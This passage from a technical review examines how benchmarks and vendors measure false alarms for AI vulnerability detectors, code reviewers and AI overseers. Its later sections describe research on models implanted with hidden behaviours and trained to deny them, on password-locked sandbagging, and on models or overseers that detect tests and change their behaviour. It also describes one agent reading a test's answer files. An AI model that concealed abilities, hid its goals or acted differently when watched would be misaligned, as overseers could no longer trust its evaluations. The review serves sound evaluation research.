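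GLM-5.2 is the exception, since it was silent about twice as often after the fix. It may have recognised many of the repairs. However, the scoring allows another explanation, because a run on the fixed snapshot counts as a true negative whenever the agent submits no file. That includes runs in which the agent used up its budget without answering, refused the task or lost its connection to the model. (The paper's formula mentions only explicit declarations that the code is clean, but its description of the protocol and its list of limitations both include the other cases.)

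This rule could account for much of some models' specificity. In 66% of tasks on the older snapshots, Qwen3.5-122B used nearly all its allowed commands without submitting anything. If it did the same on the fixed snapshots, most of its 75% specificity came from unfinished searches. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that safety training may have held GPT-5 back, because OpenAI's documentation describes the model refusing some security tasks. A refusal scores zero on the vulnerable snapshot but full marks on the fixed one.

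The static analysers' specificity looks doubtful for a different reason. Semgrep's average recall before the fix was 15.5%, so it must have flagged a correct file in at least 15.5% of the repositories. After the fix, it supposedly flagged any file in only 8.8%. Semgrep applies the same rules each time, and the repair left most of the files it had flagged unchanged, so most of its warnings should have remained. CodeQL's figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. Perhaps the evaluators counted these tools' warnings differently on the two snapshots.

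The benchmark also has no equivalent of the discrimination rate, because it averages scores from before the fix separately from scores after it. An agent that names the wrong file before the fix and no file after it gets credit for the second answer, even though it never found the flaw.

### Alarms that may be right

VLoc Bench counts any file an agent names in a patched repository as a false alarm. But the agent knows only which type of weakness to look for, and the benchmark's most common types are broad, such as resource exhaustion and improper input validation. A project that had one such flaw may well have others. The agents in CyberGym found real vulnerabilities in patched programs, so some of the alarms on VLoc Bench's patched repositories are probably correct.

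On the older snapshots, GPT-5.5 named at least one correct file in 36% of tasks, but in 48% it named only files that the fix did not touch. Because the fix leaves those files unchanged, similar reports probably make up a large part of GPT-5.5's alarms on fixed repositories. These reports may be unfounded or may describe other flaws of the same type.

GPT-5.5 named at least one file in 72% of the fixed repositories, which gives it a specificity of 27.9%, but some of those findings may be real flaws. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to check additional findings by manual review or by trying to trigger the flaws.

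The evaluation included no Anthropic models because a full run with Claude Opus 4.8 would have cost more than $600. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.5, so the scores are dated.

### Judging the reports

An evaluator can judge each report instead of looking for clean repositories. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* judged individual reports and also used a list of known flaws. It compared five specialised AI-based detectors, four traditional analysers and two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6).

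The researchers first ran the tools on code with 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types. Of the 155 in Java programs, Claude Code found 82%, Codex 64% and CodeQL 14%. Only 33% of Claude Code's 382 warnings and 52% of Codex's 192 matched a known vulnerability, though the researchers acknowledge that some of the other warnings may have been correct.

They then ran the tools on 24 actively maintained projects or parts of projects, for which they had no list of flaws. This time the AI agent Codex judged the reports, and the researchers checked a sample by hand, as described earlier. The table gives the number of reports from some of the tools and the false discovery rate among the reports judged. RepoAudit and IRIS are specialised AI-based detectors. A dash means the researchers did not use the tool on that language.

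| Tool | Reports on C and C++ | False discovery rate | Reports on Java | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 22 | 9% | 22 | 32% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 54 | 74% | 77 | 82% |
| RepoAudit (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 489 | 93% | – | – |
| IRIS (GPT-4) | – | – | 2,789 | 98% |
| IRIS (GPT-5.4) | – | – | 268 | 79% |
| CodeQL | 6,774 | 86% | 100 | 77% |
| Semgrep | 40 | 100% | 329 | 93% |

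Codex made 44 reports, nine of them false, while Claude Code made 131, 103 of them false. Codex therefore made more true reports (35 against 28) as well as fewer false ones. It made about 32 tool calls per report, against 21 for Claude Code, and the researchers think this extra checking helps explain its lower false discovery rate.

However, Codex judged its own reports as well as the other tools'. If it misread code when making a report, it could easily misread the same code again when judging that report. The researchers checked by hand up to five true and five false reports for each tool on each repository, which should include most of Codex's own. But the 94% accuracy they give is for all the tools together.

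Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. In an earlier version of the study, two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours labelling 385 warnings by hand. Both versions report a false discovery rate of 85% to 86% for CodeQL on C and C++, but their results for Spark, a small Java web framework, differ. In the earlier version, IRIS, CodeQL and Semgrep gave 17 warnings about path traversal in Spark, and the researchers judged all 17 to be false. The later version lists the same number of warnings from each tool, but its percentages imply that only nine were false. If these are the same warnings, eight verdicts were reversed.

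### Why the reports were wrong

The researchers also used Codex to sort all 5,896 false reports by their main cause, and it was right in 88% of the 425 cases they checked. In 63% of the false reports, the tool misjudged the role of some piece of code. IRIS, for example, treated adding an item to a Java map, an ordinary operation, as dangerous. In another 15%, the tool did not follow the program far enough into other functions or files.

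These totals mostly describe the noisiest tools, since IRIS with GPT-4 produced almost a third of the false reports. The causes of Claude Code's 103 false reports were more varied:

- It misjudged the role of a piece of code in 42%.
- It missed relevant code in another function or file in 19%.
- It overlooked a safety check or clean-up step in 18%.
- It followed a path that the program could never take in 15%.

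In one case, Claude Code flagged a function in the Linux kernel that could stop early without releasing memory it had allocated. There was no leak, because the calling function released the memory when this happened. In another case, an AI-based detector analysed two consecutive calls to a scrollbar function in the text editor Vim as if the first ran the version for the Haiku operating system and the second ran the version for Windows. No single build of Vim contains both versions.

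One misunderstanding can also produce thousands of false alarms. CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings on gpac, a multimedia program, and 4,827 of them arose because the program did not check whether certain functions had returned a null pointer. By the project's conventions, those functions never do so in the places where it calls them. Any figure that pools CodeQL's reports across projects depends heavily on how the evaluator treats this one pattern. (The cap of 300 judged reports per project limited its effect here.)

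### Precision from reports, specificity from clean cases

Developers can use a false discovery rate to estimate how much of the time they spend on reports will be wasted, which they can't do with a score on fixed repositories. Judging reports also gives credit for real flaws that nobody knew about, but it cannot measure specificity.

The two approaches also score a tool differently when it reports nothing, as Codex did on six of the 24 projects. On VLoc Bench's fixed snapshots, that would have earned a perfect score, but here it had no effect on the score because there were no reports to judge. A tool can still benefit from reporting too little, since one that reported only a single obvious flaw would have a false discovery rate of zero. Neither approach shows whether Codex was right to report nothing on those six projects.

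An evaluator can measure a tool's true negative rate by testing it on another tool's reports that have already been judged. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, did this with alarms from a static analyser at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Developers had examined each alarm, and dedicated reviewers had then checked their verdicts. The collection has 433 alarms about three types of bug, 328 of them false. Reviewing an alarm took 10 to 20 minutes on average.

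Du and colleagues used AI systems to decide which alarms were false. The best method, which combined a language model with static analysis, dismissed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model, while keeping a high share of the real bugs. Each false alarm is a case that lacks the reported bug, so the share dismissed is a form of specificity. But all the cases came from code that Tencent's analyser had already flagged, so the method might do better or worse on ordinary clean code, or on the false alarms of a different auditor.

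### Five negative controls

Some evaluations include a few cases with nothing to find. *Patch2Vuln* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave an agent the old and new versions of compiled Ubuntu packages and asked it to identify the vulnerability the update had fixed. The agent, running GPT-5.5, could not see the source code changes, the security advisory or the web. Software tools listed the changed functions, and the agent named the relevant one and the type of flaw, or answered "unknown" for the type.

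Twenty of the 25 updates repaired vulnerabilities, and the agent located a relevant function in ten of those 20. The other five updates had no known security fix and served as negative controls. The agent answered "unknown" on all five. David and Gervais counted these answers as correct and presented them as evidence that the agent resists inventing vulnerabilities.

In two of the controls, tcpdump and Expat, the old and new versions of the compiled file were identical, so the tools listed no changed functions and the agent had nothing to misinterpret. The other three controls tested its judgement, with 727 changed functions in the WebP image library, 303 in OpenJPEG and 20 in the compression library zlib.

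Five cases are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even with no false alarms in five independent cases, the true rate could be as high as 45% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If only the three controls with changed functions count, the limit is 63%.

The agent also answered "unknown", the accepted answer for updates that fixed no vulnerability, on at least eight of the 20 real security updates. For the archive library libarchive, it found the right functions but chose "unknown" because it couldn't confirm the flaw by running the program. So "unknown" could mean that the agent was unsure rather than that it considered the update harmless. Even a correct answer would show only that the update fixed no vulnerability, since the program itself may still contain some.

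### Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* presented an agent that scans a repository and tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment before reporting it. The agent's recall was 92% on the known and deliberately added vulnerabilities in a set of "golden" test repositories. OpenAI also promises few false positives, but the announcement gives no rate and does not mention a test on clean code.

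OpenAI renamed the agent Codex Security in March 2026 and released it more widely. By then, according to OpenAI, "false positive rates on detections" had fallen by more than 50% across all repositories in its trial. OpenAI also reported that the rate of findings with exaggerated severity had fallen by more than 90%, and that noise had fallen by 84% in one case.

OpenAI gives only relative changes, without the starting rates. A fall from 80% to 40% and a fall from 10% to 5% both halve the rate, but developers would find the two tools very different to use. OpenAI's wording suggests that it counted wrong reports as a share of all reports, which would make the measure a false discovery rate. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement who judged the reports, and again mentions no test on clean code.

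OpenAI also says that, over 30 days, the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. The company takes the fact that critical issues appeared in under 0.1% of commits as a sign that the agent keeps noise low. But an agent can have a low alarm rate and still be wrong in most of its reports, and the figure doesn't measure how many flaws the agent missed in the other commits.

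In May 2026, Anthropic published more detailed figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which selected companies use to find and fix vulnerabilities in their software through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The model had reported 23,019 vulnerabilities in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating.

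The model's precision was therefore about 91% if any real vulnerability counts as correct, but only 62% if the vulnerability must also be serious. These figures are easier to interpret than OpenAI's because Anthropic gave absolute numbers and most of the judges were outsiders. They apply to the remaining serious findings only if the assessed ones were typical, which Anthropic assumed when it estimated that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The assessment did not cover the 16,817 findings that the model rated as less serious. Like other judgements of reports, it does not measure specificity.

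Glasswing's false discovery rate of 9% is far below the 79% for Claude Code in the project-scale study, but the two are not directly comparable. Mythos Preview is a stronger model than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the Glasswing figure covers only findings that the model rated as serious.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and Glasswing partner, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview. Techzine reported that Cloudflare's team considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare judged the reports itself, rather than the model's developer, but the comparison gives no rate for either the model or the humans.

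In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic had not released the details behind its figures and was asking the public to trust it. He also noted that developers had patched almost none of the reported vulnerabilities. Slow repair does not show that the reports were wrong, since Anthropic says that people can't sort, report and fix such bugs as fast as the model finds them. But until the reports are public, outsiders cannot repeat the assessments.

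## AI reviewers and overseers of other AI systems' work

An AI overseer is an AI system that checks the work or behaviour of another AI system. It may review a coding agent's code, criticise a chatbot's answer, approve an agent's next action, or question a model to check for hidden tendencies. The meaning of "clean" depends on the task. A clean answer is correct, a clean action is harmless, and a clean model may be one that nobody has tampered with.

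Correctness can be harder to establish than the absence of a memory error, because it depends on what the code is supposed to do. Zietsman (2026) gave four AI reviewers a function that calculates an aircraft's reserve fuel, with the required flying times for jet and piston aircraft swapped. Gemini caught the mistake in all five attempts, while the other three reviewers missed it every time. Claude stated that the swapped times were the official rules. The function runs without errors, so only someone who knows the aviation rule can label it correct or incorrect.

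Zietsman cites two studies in which language models often rejected correct code when judging it against written requirements. More elaborate prompts made the models' judgements worse.

### Bugs planted in ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on ratings from human contractors, who can overlook errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) introduces CriticGPT, a model trained to help them. Given a question and ChatGPT's answer, CriticGPT quotes passages from the answer and writes a criticism of each.

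The researchers needed answers with known bugs, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also ran an existing AI critic on the code, aiming for bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. A second test set contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and a contractor had already noticed. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot, since every natural bug had already been spotted by someone.

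Contractors then rated critiques without knowing who or what had written them. They recorded separately whether a critique included the known bug and whether it contained invented bugs or "nitpicks" (trivial complaints). CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. But the humans' critiques contained far fewer invented bugs and nitpicks.

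McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more claims was more likely to include the known bug, and also more likely to include a spurious one. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + *m* × number of quoted passages.

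The predicted rating comes from a model trained on the contractors' judgements. A larger *m* favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. The researchers tried four settings but could not say which was best, because it was too expensive to collect new ratings and train a new ChatGPT at each one.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete or edit them, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone but reported fewer that didn't exist.

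None of this gives a false positive rate, because the measure of spurious claims includes nitpicks, which may be true, and every answer in the two test sets had a bug. The closest thing to error-free material was a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem with one of these answers, another person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. The other 76% of reports were presumably wrong or about something minor.

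The "flawless" labels were not very reliable either. When a second contractor rated answers with that label without seeing a critique, 6% got similarly poor ratings. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier percentage, which covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and a persuasive critique may have swayed those reviewers. The paper also doesn't report how many "flawless" answers CriticGPT did not criticise, which is needed to calculate specificity.

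### OpenAI's later code reviewer

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the whole repository and run the code. OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. The aim was to make comments with a high expected value, which the researchers define as

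P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

In an invented example, a correct comment saves a developer 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. If a correct comment saves only 10 minutes, even one that is certain to be right only breaks even. Trębacz and colleagues similarly note that pointing out a typo in someone's private notebook may do more harm than good, even if the comment is accurate.

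By contrast, OpenAI wants the automated checks it uses to train code-writing models to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise some false alarms. A false alarm rate measured on one kind of overseer is therefore a poor guide to the other's rate, even if both use the same underlying model.

OpenAI has published little about how often the Codex reviewer is wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that experienced engineers rated the reviewer's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Comments by GPT-5-Codex, a model trained for reviewing, were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant. Trębacz and colleagues give the rates of incorrect comments only in a chart.

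In practice, the reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by Codex, and the authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for changes written by people. The 46% and 53% figures don't measure precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment about a small matter or act on a mistaken one. An evaluator also can't calculate specificity from the 64% of Codex's changes that drew no comment, because nobody established which of them were free of defects.

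### Approving an agent's actions

OpenAI has published a figure closer to specificity for a different overseer, Auto-review, which decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, the restricted environment where the agent normally works. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests from OpenAI's own use of Codex in March 2026. OpenAI compared its decisions with requests that users had approved. If all the requests were harmless, the false positive rate was 0.9%.

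OpenAI also gives an approval rate of 99.93% for all of the agent's actions, including the many that stayed inside the sandbox. Counting those actions makes the apparent false alarm rate more than ten times lower without any change in Auto-review's decisions.

A user's approval is weaker evidence than a replayed attack, since people sometimes approve requests without reading them closely. Dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's real traffic, so the company tested recall on synthetic ones instead, such as unintended data transfers. An overseer that could tell synthetic cases from real ones could do well on both measures without judging danger accurately.

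### Known defects in CR-Bench-v2

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a test of code reviewers from natural defects. They started with SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects and the corresponding repairs. For each repair, they traced the faulty lines back to the pull request (a proposed code change) that introduced them. They dropped cases that involved more than one pull request and used Claude Opus 4.5 to discard defects that a careful review could not have prevented. This left 584 code changes, each with a known defect.

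Four models each reviewed 174 code changes from the human-checked part of SWE-bench, once in a single pass and once with rounds of self-criticism and revision. The best two systems, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini with self-revision, found about a third of the known defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found 8%.

Most comments do not match the known defect, so a judge model labels each comment a "bug hit", a "valid suggestion" about something else, or "noise", which covers incorrect, irrelevant and unhelpful comments. The share of noise is therefore close to a false discovery rate, though somewhat broader. Three judges labelled the same comments, with the following results for the self-revising reviewers.

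| Reviewer | Noise according to GPT-5.4 | Noise according to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Noise according to DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.6% | 10.5% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.5% | 21.5% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.0% | 24.8% | 61.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13.2% | 37.0% | 66.3% |

All three judges ranked the four reviewers in the same order, but they disagreed widely about how many comments were noise. Of GPT-5.2's roughly 1,600 comments, one judge counted about 10 as noise, another about 170 and the third about 310.

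The published prompt helps explain this, because it gives the judge a description of the known defect, the names of the files in the repair, and the comment, but not the code under review. The judge can recognise a match with the known defect but has little basis for checking a claim about any other defect. The prompt also reserves the noise label for comments that are really annoying or unhelpful, so a well-written false alarm would probably count as a valid suggestion.

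People found the task hard too. Three developers labelled 60 of GPT-5.2's comments, and each pair of developers agreed on between 48% and 75% of them. Claude's labels matched the majority label on 72% of the comments.

The first version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), defined precision as bug hits divided by all comments, so a correct comment about a different defect lowered a reviewer's precision. In that version, pushing an agent to find more bugs increased the noise. In the second version, self-revision raised both the detection rate and the share of useful comments for all four models. Both findings can be true because a reviewer that writes many more comments can produce more noise in total even if a smaller share of its comments is noise.

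Every code change in the benchmark has a defect, so Pereira and colleagues could not measure how often a reviewer criticises a sound one.

### Human review comments as the answer key

Other benchmarks score AI reviewers against what human reviewers wrote at the time. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, collected 350 pull requests with their human comments and tested eight models on 100 of them. Given only the code change and a short summary, the models found between 21% and 31% of the issues that people had raised, according to the detailed results. (The paper's abstract puts the bottom of the range at 15%.)

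SWE-PRBench measures a different skill from CR-Bench-v2. The defects in CR-Bench-v2 all got past any human review, because they were still in the project when somebody later reported them. The issues in SWE-PRBench were noticed by human reviewers and may be matters of opinion. An AI reviewer that found only what people miss would do well on CR-Bench-v2 and badly on SWE-PRBench.

Human reviewers don't list every problem, so Kumar does not count an AI reviewer's comment as false just because no person raised the same issue. A judge model labels a comment "confirmed" if a person raised the same issue, "plausible" if it is accurate but nobody raised it, and "fabricated" if it makes false claims or refers to code that the reviewing model was not shown. The fabricated share ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 42% for Llama 3.3 70B. This is a false discovery rate, because it is a share of the comments,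 though Kumar calls it a false positive rate.

The prompt set a target of four to six issues per change, which may have encouraged false alarms when a model found fewer real problems. The study had no clean changes on which to test this, because Kumar kept only pull requests with at least two substantive human comments.

All eight models also scored lower overall with the most surrounding code in the prompt than with the least. Trębacz and colleagues, by contrast, found that access to the repository reduced false alarms. The results may differ because their reviewer could run the code and choose what to read, while Kumar's models received a fixed selection of text.

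### Audits of models with implanted behaviours

An overseer can also examine a model instead of its output. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another makes up citations about AI safety. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

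An AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many text openings for the audited model to continue.

This scoring does not penalise false accusations, since an auditor succeeds if any one of its ten guesses is right. An auditor that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time without examining the model.

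The benchmark has no clean controls. Sheshadri and colleagues used the unaltered Llama model only to confirm that the altered versions showed each behaviour more strongly, and the main text gives no false-accusation rate for the agent. There are signs that false accusations could be a problem. One tool changes a model's internal activations to make it more honest, but models often responded by admitting to faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

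Even an unaltered model would be an imperfect control. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing quirks, so an agent might correctly report a quirk that nobody had implanted. Old bugs in a host program cause the same problem.

### Innocent models in a sandbagging audit

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included clean controls, although the auditors were people using AI tools. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

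The password serves the same purpose as the input that triggers an injected bug. When the researchers supply it, the model's scores rise, which proves that the model was hiding something. No similar test can prove a model innocent, because a model with low scores may have lost the ability or be concealing it. The researchers therefore required each innocent model to score at most five percentage points below the model it came from on every task in the game. They left out one task for two of the models because those models' scores on it had dropped too far.

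They also made the innocent models look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it seemed weak for its size. The table shows how likely the auditors thought each model was to be sandbagging, before and after they were allowed to train the models.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
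|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |

The auditors wrongly flagged all three control models in the first phase and two of the three in the second. With only three controls, two false alarms are compatible with an underlying false positive rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%, and Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to estimate rates.

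In the second phase, the auditors began training models on a few correct answers to see whether their scores jumped. A single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Yew. Taylor and colleagues think the test would probably have made the auditors less suspicious of Yew, but that some of the false alarms about Baobab would have been hard to avoid.

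### From planted faults to real use

An overseer's results can depend heavily on how researchers plant a fault. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the same 14 behaviours using four combinations of training methods. The auditing agent's success rate, averaged over all the tools, was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The researchers do not know which group best resembles the models auditors will face in future.

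Small accidents in a test can affect the results as much. One of Zietsman's planted bugs was in a function that assigns gas deliveries to the right day. Amazon Q caught it in all five attempts, but in only two after Zietsman removed an unused line of code that had served as a hint. Gemini's test had to be rerun because Gemini had found and read the files containing the correct specifications.

McAleese and colleagues checked whether their planted bugs were recognisable. They trained classifiers to tell edited answers from unedited ones. Small classifiers did poorly, but larger ones did steadily better. A much more capable overseer might therefore rely on signs of editing instead of finding the bug itself.

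Overseers may also detect that they are being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models can do this and may then behave differently. Every case in CR-Bench-v2, SWE-PRBench and AuditBench has something to find, so an overseer that identifies a probable test has good reason to report a fault even on weak evidence. This would raise its recall on the test, but the extra false alarms would show up only if the test included clean cases. The same overseer might report fewer faults in ordinary work.

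When an overseer audits a model, the model may recognise the test too. If the model behaves well only because it suspects an audit, an evaluator may label it clean and then count the overseer's correct accusation as a false alarm. None of these studies compared false alarm rates with and without such suspicion, so the size of either effect is unknown.
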